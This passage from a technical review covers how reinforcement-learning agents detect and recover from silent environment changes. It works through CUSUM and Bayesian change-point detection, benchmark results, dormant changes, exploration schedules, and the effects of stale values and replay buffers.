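Suppose the left gate's probability of opening falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, while the right gate's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Going left now loses 0.1 per step compared with going right. But the always-left agent can detect the change only from the left gate, where each outcome provides only 0.028 nats of evidence, about a thirtieth as much as after a full swap. With γ = 1,024, the formula gives a delay of about 246 steps and a loss of about 25 units of reward, compared with about 5 for the swap.

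These figures exaggerate the difference. With such a weak signal, a threshold of ln 1,024 puts false alarms tens of thousands of steps apart, which is far rarer than necessary. A monitor with about the same actual false-alarm rate as the one for the swap would need about 113 steps to detect the smaller change. The agent would lose 11 units in that time, still more than twice the loss from the larger change.

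For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in probability, so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. If the left gate fell only to 0.75, the formula would give a delay of about 940 steps. The agent would lose 0.05 units on each step, or 47 in total, if the regime lasted that long. In a regime of 500 steps, it could lose at most 25 units. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also makes the general point that faint changes take long to detect.

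The agent could detect the change much sooner if it sometimes tried the right gate, where the probability has risen by 0.6. If the left gate had not changed, the change would be dormant, meaning that D would be zero and the agent would never detect the change by waiting.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM requires the distribution of outcomes after the change to be specified in advance, but Bayesian online change-point detection can estimate it from the outcomes as they arrive. Fearnhead and Liu developed the Bayesian method independently of Adams and MacKay, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), which applies it to rewards.

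The method tracks the run length, which *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) defines as the number of steps since the last change point. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero (*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, 2007). The probability of a drop is the hazard, h. With a constant hazard of 0.01, regimes last 100 steps on average, as in the earlier example of gates that swap at random.

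The monitor keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them as follows:

1. It allows for a change by moving a share h of each probability to a run length of zero. The rest moves to a run length one step longer.
2. For each run length, it predicts the next outcome using only the data since that run began.
3. It observes the outcome, multiplies each run length's probability by the probability that this run length gave to the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

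Suppose the left gate has opened in 80 of the 100 steps since the last known change, and the monitor initially treats every opening probability as equally likely. If the old regime continues, the monitor assigns a probability of 21/102, or about 0.21, to finding the gate shut. If a new regime has begun, the probability is 0.5, because the monitor has no data from it yet. The table shows the probability the monitor assigns to a change having occurred after a run of shut gates, with h = 0.01. The last column shows the same probability for a monitor that is given the opening probabilities of regimes A and B and initially assigns probability 1 to regime A.

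| Shut gates in a row | Learns the probabilities from data | Knows both regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 46% |
| 4 | 56% | 78% |
| 5 | 81% | 93% |

When the new regime is unknown, the evidence is weaker because the monitor has to spread its predictions over many possible opening probabilities. But it can respond to changes that nobody specified in advance.

The agent can respond to a change without waiting for an alarm. *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) describes how the method combines the predictions for all run lengths into one forecast, weighting each by its probability. As a long run becomes less likely, the forecast gradually depends less on old data. The agent could use such forecasts to switch gates as soon as the other one looks better.

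An accurate hazard also helps when the signal is weak. *Quickest Change Detection* shows that in a Bayesian test that knows both regimes, the hazard h adds −ln(1 − h) nats of evidence per step, or about 0.01 nats when h = 0.01. This makes almost no difference after a full swap, but when the left gate falls only to 0.7, it adds about a third to the evidence from each outcome and shortens the expected delay by about a quarter.

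The main practical drawback is that the number of possible run lengths grows by one at every step, which increases the memory and work needed for each update. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose probability has become very small.

### Monitoring without knowing the new rules

CUSUM can also work without a model of the new regime. In the version that Mittag and colleagues include in OOD-RL-Bench, their benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, the total is

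g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

Here e is any number that tends to rise when something goes wrong, v is its normal average, and k is a slack term that stops small fluctuations from adding up. The total grows steadily only if the average of e rises above v + k.

For the gates, e can be 1 for a shut gate and 0 for an open one, with v = 0.2. A slack of 0.3 adds 0.5 for each failure and subtracts 0.5 for each success, so a threshold of 2.5 gives the earlier rule of a net five failures. A slack of 0.05 suits the smaller change. The table compares the two settings, with thresholds chosen to give them almost equal false-alarm rates.

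| Slack | Threshold | Average steps between false alarms | Average delay when the left gate falls to 0.2 | Average delay when it falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2,265 | 8 steps | 286 steps |
| 0.05 | 7.25 | 2,280 | 13–14 steps | 113 steps |

With the larger slack, the total still tends to fall when the gate opens 70 per cent of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm only after a chance run of failures. The smaller slack detects a full swap about 6 steps later, and the agent loses less than 4 units of reward as a result, but it detects the smaller change 173 steps sooner. A designer who doesn't know how large a change to expect may therefore prefer to choose the slack for small changes.

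*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) formally treats the case where the distributions before and after the change are not known exactly. It specifies a set of possible distributions for each and builds a CUSUM test for the least favourable pair. This test will generally detect the change more slowly than one built for the true pair, but building that one requires knowing the pair.

### Reward, prediction error and behaviour

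Reward is the simplest quantity to monitor. It requires no model, and a fall in reward is usually what the designer cares about. But reward may be rare. If a task gives reward only at the end of a 200-step episode, the monitor gets one data point for every 200 transitions. A deployed robot may receive no reward signal at all.

A monitor can use a learned world model to look for changes at every step. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the monitor checks whether the prediction error is larger than usual. This can reveal changed transitions before they affect reward. But it can also raise alarms about changes that don't affect the task, and it will miss a change that affects only rewards unless the model predicts rewards too. In GLOVE's FrozenLake test, where only the rewards change, a model that predicts only the agent's position would have no unusual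 errors.

Some methods, such as BADA, monitor the agent's behaviour, which can also reveal a change. A robot on a slippery floor may correct its balance more often or visit unusual positions. In the gates example, however, the frozen always-left policy behaves identically before and after the swap. A policy that keeps learning will eventually behave differently, but by then it has already begun to respond to the change, so the alarm may come too late to help much.

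### Detection in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench shows how much detection depends on the type of change. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft, then froze the policy. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes and tested them on nine disturbances, with 20 episodes for each. Each disturbance began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps to detect it.

The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen disturbed step higher than a randomly chosen step from the same part of an undisturbed episode. It is not a detection rate. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best AUROC for six of the disturbances, the average delay of the detector that achieved it, and the shortest average delay of any detector.

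| Disturbance | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay | AUROC of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded observations shift to a new range | 0.997 | 0 steps | 0 steps | 0.981 |
| An engine command sticks | 0.919 | 45 | 32 | 0.889 |
| Every movement becomes larger | 0.927 | 297 | 27 | 0.899 |
| Movements become larger over 200 steps | 0.869 | 326 | 81 | 0.799 |
| Movements become larger only when the policy uses the main engine | 0.636 | 334 | 146 | 0.470 |
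| Recorded observations arrive late | 0.697 | 323 | 73 | 0.533 |

The other three disturbances corrupted the observations with noise, missing values or shuffled readings. For each, one detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998 and a delay of less than one step.

For the first row, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded observations after the episode had ended, so the rules of the game stayed the same and the policy never had to react. They call this a "regime switch", but it is not a change of regime as defined earlier. The next four rows are closer to a silent change because the disturbance affected the spacecraft during flight, and it was much harder to detect.

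PEDM, the detector that samples possible next states, had the best AUROC in all three rows with larger movements but was extremely slow to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest error in normal validation data, and the errors on most disturbed steps stayed below it. Mittag and colleagues counted an episode without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, so the average of 334 in the fifth row means PEDM never raised an alarm in time.

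Lowering the threshold would cause many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of disturbed steps when every movement became larger, PEDM would also have to flag 17 per cent of normal steps. When only main-engine movements changed, it would have to flag 88 per cent of normal steps to catch the same share. PEDM was better at detecting larger changes, with an AUROC of 0.61 when movements were 15 per cent larger and 0.93 when they were 2.2 times as large.

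The delays are not directly comparable because the detectors had different false-alarm rates. CUSUM was the fastest to detect the main-engine change, but its AUROC of 0.470 was worse than chance, so its early alarms are little evidence of a change. Across all nine disturbances, CUSUM's average AUROC was 0.495, the lowest of the eight detectors.

The proof that CUSUM is optimal does not apply here, because it assumes that outcomes before the change are independent and all follow the same distribution, as they do at the gates. A spacecraft's height and speed change throughout a normal descent, so a monitor can mistake the later part of an episode for a change. When Mittag and colleagues tested undisturbed episodes as if a change had occurred at step 166, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.64 for detecting this nonexistent change. These results come from one game and one policy and may not carry over to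 other tasks, but any system whose normal behaviour varies over an episode could have the same problem.

### When the robot falls before the alarm

Fast detection is useful only if the agent survives long enough to benefit. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested this with four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Hong used PPO to train a policy for each robot, and also trained a world model to predict the robot's next state. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a slowly growing error to the velocity readings for up to 700 more steps. After t steps the error was εt, where ε sets the rate of drift.

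Hong compared three families of detector, all based on the world model's prediction error:

- The z-score detectors looked for a smoothed error far above its normal level.
- The variance detectors looked for unusual variability over 50 steps.
- The percentile detectors looked for errors above nearly all of those seen in normal operation.

With 80 episodes per condition, detection rates rose sharply from near 0 to near 100 per cent as the drift rate crossed a threshold, which depended on the detector and the robot. For the z-score detectors, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 on HalfCheetah and between 0.007 and 0.012 on Hopper. More accurate world models did not lower it. On HalfCheetah, it hardly moved even though the average error fell from 0.254 with the smallest model to 0.145 with the largest. Hong explains that the z-score measures errors relative to their normal variation,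 which also shrinks as the model improves.

Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but the threshold probably depends on episode length too. A linear drift keeps growing, and the episodes end after 700 steps of it, so a drift too slow to detect in that time might well become detectable in a longer episode.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness". It also happened to a lesser extent in Walker2d, but not in the more stable HalfCheetah or Ant. At very high drift rates, the detectors could respond before Hopper fell, so intermediate rates were the most dangerous.

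Under the classical limit, a monitor allowed one false alarm per million steps needs roughly ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, of evidence to detect a change. Detecting it within 25 steps requires at least 0.55 nats per step, about two-thirds of what each outcome supplies after the gates swap. If a change supplies less evidence than that, a better detector will not be enough, and the designer would have to accept more false alarms, use a more informative signal or make the robot harder to knock over.

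Hopper's policy was also fragile, since it fell in about half of runs even with almost no drift. That fragility alone can't explain the early falls. If the chance of falling were the same at every step and half of the runs ended in a fall within 700 steps, only about 2 per cent would end in the first 25. But a more robust policy might have stayed upright long enough for an alarm.

A more basic limitation is that Hong corrupted the sensors and left the environment's dynamics unchanged. The study therefore shows that a policy can fail before a prediction-error monitor responds, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when the dynamics change.

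Hong also claims that these methods cannot detect periodic drift. In this test, the error added to the velocity readings was ε sin(2πt/100), and no detector found it at any setting. The comparison with linear drift is misleading, because the periodic error never exceeds ε while the linear error grows to 700ε.

Hong argues that positive and negative errors cancel out, but the monitors use squared prediction errors, which don't cancel. The near-zero detection rate is also hard to reconcile with the false alarms on Walker2d, where the detectors fired in 12 to 44 per cent of episodes with almost no drift. A fairer test would compare periodic and linear errors of the same maximum size.

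Hong rejected CUSUM for this task because it raised false alarms in over 95 per cent of episodes without drift. CUSUM assumes a stable baseline, but the world model's errors varied even in normal operation, a problem similar to the one in the lunar lander.

### Faults that resemble a change during training

An alarm during training may have a different cause, because the software that runs the environment can send the wrong data to the program that trains the agent without an error message. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) introduced such faults while training PPO policies on four simulated control tasks. They replaced, rounded or zeroed observations, actions and rewards, and altered the signals that mark the end of an episode. Each fault affected anything from a single value to every value it could reach.

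The learning curve, which plots reward during training, revealed few of these faults. When a fault affected at most 10 per cent of values, a minimum-improvement test caught at most one faulty run in ten. A comparison with ten normal training runs caught at most 21 per cent. Most of the missed faults did little harm. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both tests, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below normal ones.

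A serious fault can also look like perfect performance on a reward monitor. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero in Pendulum, a task in which all normal rewards are negative, the logged training score was a perfect 0. In a correct copy of the environment, the resulting policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Gou and Lu caught such faults by recording every step on both sides of the connection and comparing the two records. The comparison found the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it and added a median of 3 per cent to training time on Pendulum.

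The experiments provide no direct evidence about silent changes during training, because the environment's rules stayed the same. Comparing records would not detect such a change, because the records would still agree. If the gates swapped, for example, both records would correctly show more shut left gates. The comparison is useful after another monitor has raised an alarm, because matching records rule out a data fault between the environment and the trainer.

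## Changes that the agent's own data cannot reveal

A dormant change does not affect the agent's data. For example, an agent that always goes left gets no data showing that the right gate has improved from 0.2 to 0.9. Better statistical analysis can't detect the change, so the agent has to act differently or get information from elsewhere.

### Two environments with the same data

A policy and an environment together assign a probability to every possible trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. Nguyen and Huynh call a change dormant under a policy π if these probabilities are the same in the old and new environments. With rewards included, the condition is

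P_A^π(trajectory) = P_B^π(trajectory)

for every trajectory that starts at the change point and ends before the agent gets a new task.

A change is dormant if the policy never takes an action whose effects have changed. The probability of a trajectory is a product with one term, π(a | s) · p(s′, r | s, a), for each step. The policy's part of each term is the same in both environments, and the environment's part differs only where the rules differ. If the agent never goes there, the two products are equal. The divergence between the two sets of data, which measures the total evidence for a change, is then

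D = E_B[Σ ln(p_B(s′, r | s, a)/p_A(s′, r | s, a))] = 0

because every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

This rules out every passive detector, including those that don't use likelihoods. An alarm depends only on the trajectory and perhaps on the monitor's own random numbers, so if the trajectories have the same distribution in both environments, the alarms do too. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of unchanged runs will also raise an alarm in 5 per cent of runs with a dormant change, however long the runs are. The CUSUM monitor that averaged 2,265 steps between false alarms at the gates would take just as long on average to raise an alarm when the right gate had improved, so the alarm would not be evidence of the improvement.

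The agent may still have a reason to check for changes. If the right gate's rule changes with probability 0.001 per step, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one change in 1,000 steps. This estimate depends only on the prior and the elapsed time, so it does not show what has changed. The proof covers only what the agent observes. A wear sensor on an unused joint could reveal damage even if the robot does not change its behaviour.

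### Hidden damage and missed opportunities

One form of dormant change is a fault in something the agent isn't currently using. Nguyen and Huynh mention industrial systems that keep a redundant actuator in reserve. If that actuator seizes, the plant runs as well as before, and even an oracle could not improve its present output. The failure appears when a later task needs the actuator, perhaps months after the change point, and someone investigating it might blame the new task.

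In the other form, a better option becomes available, as when the right gate improves. The always-left agent then earns 0.1 less per step than it could, although its reward record looks normal.

### The shortcut maze

The standard example of a missed opportunity is the shortcut maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a set of course exercises, reprints the maze. The agent uses an algorithm called Dyna-Q. After each real step, Dyna-Q updates its estimate of the action's value and stores the outcome in a model of the maze. It then practises on n remembered steps from the model. This practice, called planning, speeds up learning. In another maze from the same chapter, an agent with 50 planning steps per real step reached near-optimal performance in three episodes, compared with about 25 for an agent that didn't plan.

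At first, the best route in the shortcut maze goes around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, a shorter route opens on the right, and the old one still works. The Dyna-Q agent never switched to the shortcut. Its model contained no opening on the right, so more planning made it less likely to go there.

Random exploration rarely solves this problem, because the agent has to make several unusual moves in a row. Suppose it chooses at random among four actions on one step in ten, and the shortcut requires five particular moves that it would not otherwise make. Each has a probability of 0.025, so the chance of making all five in a row is about 1 in 100 million.

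Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions that the agent has not tried recently. Mahmood (2020), in *Planning, Learning and Acting*, describes the rule, which replaces the reward r during planning with

r + κ√τ(s, a)

Here τ(s, a) is the number of steps since the agent last tried action a in state s, and κ scales the bonus. Planning can also include actions the agent has never tried from a state it has visited. Because the bonus is used in planning, it raises the value of states that lead to a neglected part of the maze. The agent can therefore plan a whole trip there, and Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut.

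Dyna-Q+'s lead over Dyna-Q narrowed slightly during the first part of the experiment, before the shortcut opened, as noted in an exercise in the textbook. This was probably because Dyna-Q+ kept revisiting places where nothing had changed.

In the gate example, κ determines how much reward the agent loses by testing. If the agent estimates the left gate's reward at 0.8 and the right gate's at 0.2, it will try the right gate when κ√τ exceeds about 0.6. With κ = 0.06, this happens every 100 steps, and the agent loses an average of 0.006 in reward per step while the old rules hold. If κ is halved, the agent tests the right gate a quarter as often.

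Because the gates are noisy, one test is not enough to detect the improvement, as it would be to find an opening in a maze that always responds the same way. The right gate is only 4.5 times as likely to be open after the improvement as before it. By the formula used earlier, a monitor with at least 1,024 tests between false alarms would need about six tests to detect the improvement, which would take about 600 steps at one test per 100 steps.

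The square-root bonus is a rule of thumb. Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* instead derives bonuses from a statistical model of uncertainty about the world and tests them in mazes with movable barriers. These bonuses are also approximations, because the exact balance between exploring and earning reward is generally too hard to compute.

### How training removes exploration

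Reinforcement learning tends to make dormant changes more likely, because it trains the agent to abandon actions that bring less reward. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about bandits, which are decision problems, like the two gates, where actions bring rewards but don't affect later states. Good learning algorithms quickly concentrate on the best action, so they can miss changes in the others.

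The table shows how this affects detection when the right gate improves from 0.2 to 0.9. Each try of the right gate gives 1.15 nats of evidence on average. The delay shown is the theoretical minimum when false alarms must be at least 1,024 steps apart.

| Probability of trying the right gate | Evidence per step | Approximate detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.115 nats | 60 steps |
| 1% | 0.0115 nats | 600 steps |
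| 0.1% | 0.00115 nats | 6,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

An agent that learned regime A thoroughly is therefore slower to discover the better gate than one that learned it badly. If developers set the policy to always take its most probable action at deployment, they remove the remaining randomness, and a change that was hard to detect becomes dormant.

Training can hide damage. If a robot earns its reward most efficiently without using one of its joints, training will favour a policy that leaves the joint idle, and the robot's data will not show whether the joint still works.

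### Test movements for weakened motors

Nguyen and Huynh built a method for finding hidden damage before it affects a task. The agent first makes a few test movements to find out whether a motor has weakened, and which one. If it raises an alarm, it can make a few more to estimate how much strength the motor has left. It does this before it knows its next task, then prepares a corrected policy for each possible task, along with a safe fallback.

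To interpret a test, the method compares the robot's movement with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a weakened motor. Suppose two sensors should read 10 and 8 if the motor is healthy, and 6 and 5 if it is weak. The expected effect of the fault is then (−4, −3). The matched-response score measures how far the observed deviation from the healthy prediction points in that direction:

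S = (observed deviation · expected deviation)/length of expected deviation

If the sensors read 6 and 6, the deviation is (−4, −2) and the score is (16 + 6)/5 = 4.4, close to the 5 that the predicted fault would give. If they read 13 and 4, the deviation is (3, −4) and the score is 0. The second deviation is as large as the one expected from the fault, so an ordinary prediction-error monitor might raise an alarm, even though the deviation doesn't resemble the effect of a weak motor.

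The agent sorts each score into one of five ranges and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which motor has changed. It chooses the next test by how much the result should reduce expected harm to future tasks, relative to the test's cost. It also uses the exact score to estimate the motor's remaining strength, but only if a score in that range is more likely with a fault than in normal operation.

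The correction multiplies the motor's commands to make up for lost strength. If the agent knew that a motor retained 35 per cent of its strength, it would multiply the commands by about 2.9, up to the motor's limit. The agent then predicts the corrected policy's return and subtracts three standard deviations to get a cautious estimate. If this estimate is below a required level, the agent uses the fallback.

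In 80 per cent of trials in the main experiments, one motor in a simulated robot dropped to 35 per cent of its strength. The agent could make one test movement every five rounds, which allowed an average of about five tests between the change and the new task. Nguyen and Huynh set the alarm threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The table shows the percentage of changes detected by their method and by the best of seven alternatives.

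| Robot | Motors that might have weakened | Nguyen and Huynh's method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0 | 33.5 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5 | 32.5 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5 | 24.0 |

The paper's headline averages are 75.6 per cent for the new method and 59.5 per cent for the best alternative. They cover Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant but exclude Humanoid, where a simpler method did better. The number of possible faults probably explains much of the pattern, since five tests can't cover 16 motors one at a time.

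The corrections worked well on the same four robots. On a scale where 1 is perfect tracking of the intended movement, the average return was 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. Without any extra movements after the alarm, it was 0.91, compared with 0.77. The lower estimates were less reliable. They should fail at most 10 per cent of the time, but their reported failure rate was 15.4 per cent. Every alternative had a higher failure rate.

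The method's advantage shrank for milder faults. In tests on a walking robot and a racing car, it had the lowest loss when the faulty part kept 30 per cent of its strength, but only tied with two alternatives at 70 per cent. Another experiment used faults of a different severity from those in the calibration data. At half strength, the method's corrected policies again performed better than the alternatives, with a return of 0.935 against 0.906. But its loss across healthy and faulty trials was 0.769, compared with 0.722 for the best alternative. Nguyen and Huynh attribute the higher loss to errors in locating the fault, raising alarms and using the fallback.

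The method assumes that at most one mechanism changes and that its designers know the possible faults and have calibrated tests for them in advance. It also works best when a motor's response varies steadily with its strength. In a simulated battery pack, where the response was strongly nonlinear, the method's confidence in a wrong estimate increased.

Faults may also stay dormant less often in practice than in these experiments. The "deployed policy" was a scripted pulse on a single motor, so all the other motors were idle. A trained walking policy would probably use most of its motors and reveal some faults without tests. Each test also started from a saved reset state, which a real robot may not be able to return to.

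### The price of a test

If the old rules still hold, the agent loses 0.6 units of reward each time it tests the right gate. For a physical robot, a test can also cause an accident. The walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step and has a value of 100. If each test carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall from which it can't get up, testing every 100 steps lowers its value to about 99, and testing every 10 steps to about 91. Nguyen and Huynh apply a small fixed penalty to each step of a test, and acknowledge that this may not fully capture the downsides of testing on larger physical machines.

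Small test movements can sometimes help reveal a fault without disturbing the main task much. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) simulates a Mars satellite that may have lost torque along one of its three axes. When the satellite followed its normal control law, the diagnosis failed more than 45 per cent of the time, even with a long record of data. Control inputs chosen to help identify the fault reduced the failure rate rapidly and shortened the delay. In one plotted trial, the satellite's orientation followed a similar path with and without these inputs, because they were small and brief. Stricter limits on the inputs made diagnosis less reliable, so a designer may have to accept some disturbance to get a reliable diagnosis.

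An agent can also use fewer tests if each one checks several things. In the bandit problems of Gerogiannis and colleagues, an agent that can select three of 12 items at a time, and see the result for each, needs only four selections to check them all.

### How often to test

The best interval between tests depends on how often the environment changes. Suppose the agent tests the right gate every m steps, and a dormant improvement worth 0.1 per step happens once every D steps on average. The tests cost 0.6/m per step. Detection takes about six tests, or 6m steps, so each change costs about 0.6m before the agent responds. The total cost per step is roughly

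0.6/m + 0.6m/D

which is lowest when m = √D. If changes are 10,000 steps apart, the agent should test every 100 steps, at a total cost of 0.012 per step. Testing twice or half as often raises the cost only to 0.015, so a rough guess at D is good enough. Testing ten times too often or too rarely raises it to about 0.06.

An agent that doesn't know the rate of change can estimate it from its own alarms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, add scheduled probing to an ordinary learning algorithm. In a probing episode, the agent acts at random, and a detector checks for changes in the rewards and transitions of every state and action. The learner never uses this data. After an alarm, it starts again from nothing. The share of probing episodes is

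α = √(kSAH)/(2√T log² T)

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. The number k starts at 1 and increases by 1 with each alarm. Apart from the logarithm, the dependence on k/T is the same square-root rule as at the gates.

With this schedule, DARLING's dynamic regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when the number of changes is not known in advance. The proof requires that each regime last long enough for the detector to collect its samples, and that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability at every step of an episode. In a maze with a distant shortcut, that minimum could be tiny.

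In experiments on ten simulated tasks, DARLING earned more reward than every alternative in all the settings with abrupt changes, even though almost all of those settings violated these assumptions. Probing may have contributed little to this success. For a task with 25 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, the formula (with natural logarithms) gives a starting rate of one probing episode in about 1,170. Unless alarms raised that rate, a run of 50,000 episodes would contain about 43 probing episodes. They would supply 860 observations for 2,000 combinations of state, action and step, far too few to detect most changes. Good results in a task of that size would probably be due more to the underlying learner than to probing.

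The main argument for testing actions on a schedule is that a dormant change never sets off an alarm that would prompt a test. Scheduled tests also guarantee some data about every action they cover, however confident the policy has become.

But scheduled tests keep reducing reward and adding risk even if the environment never changes, and poorly chosen tests can waste most of the effort. One of the alternatives Nguyen and Huynh tried, repeating a fixed sequence of test movements, detected only 32.1 per cent of changes on the four robots, while random tests detected 33.9 per cent. Gerogiannis and colleagues found in bandit experiments that learning which actions to test could improve performance and detect changes sooner than testing them in strict rotation.

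Scheduled tests are easiest to justify when they use few resources and can be undone, as they can at the gates. If a single test could wreck the machine, inspecting the machine during maintenance or adding a sensor may be a better way to find hidden damage.

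## Why agents that keep learning are slow to recover

The frozen always-left policy never recovers from a swap of the gates. An agent that keeps updating its weights can recover, but it starts with values, data and habits it acquired under the old rules. If it uses a neural network, its ability to learn may also have declined.

### Values learned under the old rules

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. The choice of gate doesn't affect later steps, so the agent can ignore future rewards here. With a learning rate of 0.1, its update after a reward r is

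Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

Suppose the agent picks the gate with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and picks at random otherwise. After a long regime A, its estimates are near 0.8 for the left gate and 0.2 for the right, so it goes left on 95 per cent of steps. When the gates swap, the left estimate starts to fall towards 0.2, but the right one can rise only on the 5 per cent of steps when the agent goes right. Averaged over choices and rewards, the estimates n steps after the swap are

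Q_left = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.905ⁿ

Q_right = 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.995ⁿ

The agent prefers the right gate once 0.905ⁿ + 0.995ⁿ falls below 1. The sum is 1.007 at step 22 and 0.992 at step 23, so the preference changes after about 22 steps. The agent earns 0.23 per step until then and 0.77 afterwards.

Both estimates are about 0.26 when they cross, and the agent has tried the right gate only about once since the swap. It switches mainly because the left gate is now as bad as the agent previously estimated the right gate to be. Relearning takes far longer if the left gate doesn't get worse. When only the right gate improves, from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent needs about 390 steps to prefer it. A good detector with false alarms 1,024 steps apart would need about 120 steps to detect the change from the same data.

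These calculations ignore sampling noise. In a real run, the left estimate fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so some agents switch well before step 22 and others well after. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but makes the agent more sensitive to unlucky rewards.

| Learning rate | Steps to prefer the right gate after a swap | Shut left gates in a row that change the preference in regime A |
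|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 115 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 |

In regime A, the left gate is shut four times in a row about once every 780 steps, so the fastest agent in the table would regularly abandon the better gate even though nothing had changed.

An agent at the other extreme gives all its past outcomes equal weight, as if its learning rate shrank with every step. After 10,000 steps of regime A, it needs 10,000 steps of regime B before its two averages are equal. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in a switching environment where Q-learning with a fixed learning rate consistently outperformed a version that converged.

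Stale values take longer to correct when a task has many states, because each state's estimate depends on the next state's. Suppose a corridor has ten rooms and the reward at the end disappears. Basic Q-learning updates each room's value using the value of the next room. The first episode lowers only the last room's value, and the first room's value doesn't start to fall until the tenth episode.

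### Experience from the old regime

Many agents also store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. A common size is one million transitions. If the buffer is full when the rules change, and each new transition replaces the oldest, half of the buffer is still data from before the change 500,000 steps later, and it takes a million steps to replace all of it.

In the gates example, suppose a fraction f of the buffer comes from regime B. The average reward in the buffer is then 0.8 − 0.6f for going left and 0.2 + 0.6f for going right. An agent whose estimates match these averages would keep preferring the left gate until f reaches one half, which takes 500,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 transitions would cut this to 5,000 steps, but the agent would train on less varied data and would soon lose all its data from regime A.

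Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, found a related problem in Dreamer. This agent learns a world model from replayed experience and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. They let a novelty-seeking version explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps, then added a magenta ball. The agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start. It had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but uniform sampling gave those observations too little weight in training.

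Curious Replay changes the sampling. It draws each stored transition i with a probability proportional to its priority

pᵢ = cβ^(vᵢ) + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α

Here vᵢ is the number of times the agent has trained on the transition, Lᵢ is the world model's loss on it, and the other symbols are constants. The first term favours new data. With β = 0.7, for example, it falls to 3 per cent of its starting value after ten replays. The second term favours transitions that the model predicts badly.

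With this rule, the agent took less than a sixth as long to touch the ball. Curious Replay also raised Dreamer's score on Crafter, an open-world survival game, from 14.5 to 19.4, which was a record in 2023 but doesn't show what current agents can do. In another test, Kauvar and colleagues restricted the joints of simulated bodies and released them after 500,000 steps. This is closer to a silent change than the arrival of a coloured ball. Agents using Curious Replay again adapted better than those using uniform sampling.

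The formula may work less well when the change is fully silent. After the gates are swapped, old and new transitions have the same inputs but conflicting outcomes, whereas data about the ball don't contradict data about the empty arena. As the model learns regime B, its loss on the old transitions rises, so the second term will tend to make the agent replay them more often. The first term counteracts this only while the new data have low counts. If regime A returns, though, any old data still in the buffer will be useful.

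Ordinary noise can distort the model, even though the method has no alarm that could be false. In regime A, the left gate is less likely to be shut than open, so each shut gate produces a larger loss and gets more replays. If the replay priority were equal to the loss, with no correction for the uneven sampling, a model of regime A would settle on a probability of about 0.64 that the left gate opens, instead of 0.8.

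Curious Replay trains the world model and the policy on the same samples. In 2024, Balloch used Dual Objective Priority Sampling (DOPS) to give each transition one priority for training the world model and another for training the policy, because the data that best correct the model may not best improve behaviour. Balloch tested DOPS on a simulated walker whose thigh length changed from 0.175 to 0.3 metres, and on the reverse change.

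### When exploration has faded

Methods such as PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and for them confidence is a handicap. Let p be the probability of going right, and let the policy's single weight be θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). After the swap, the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is

0.6 × p(1 − p)

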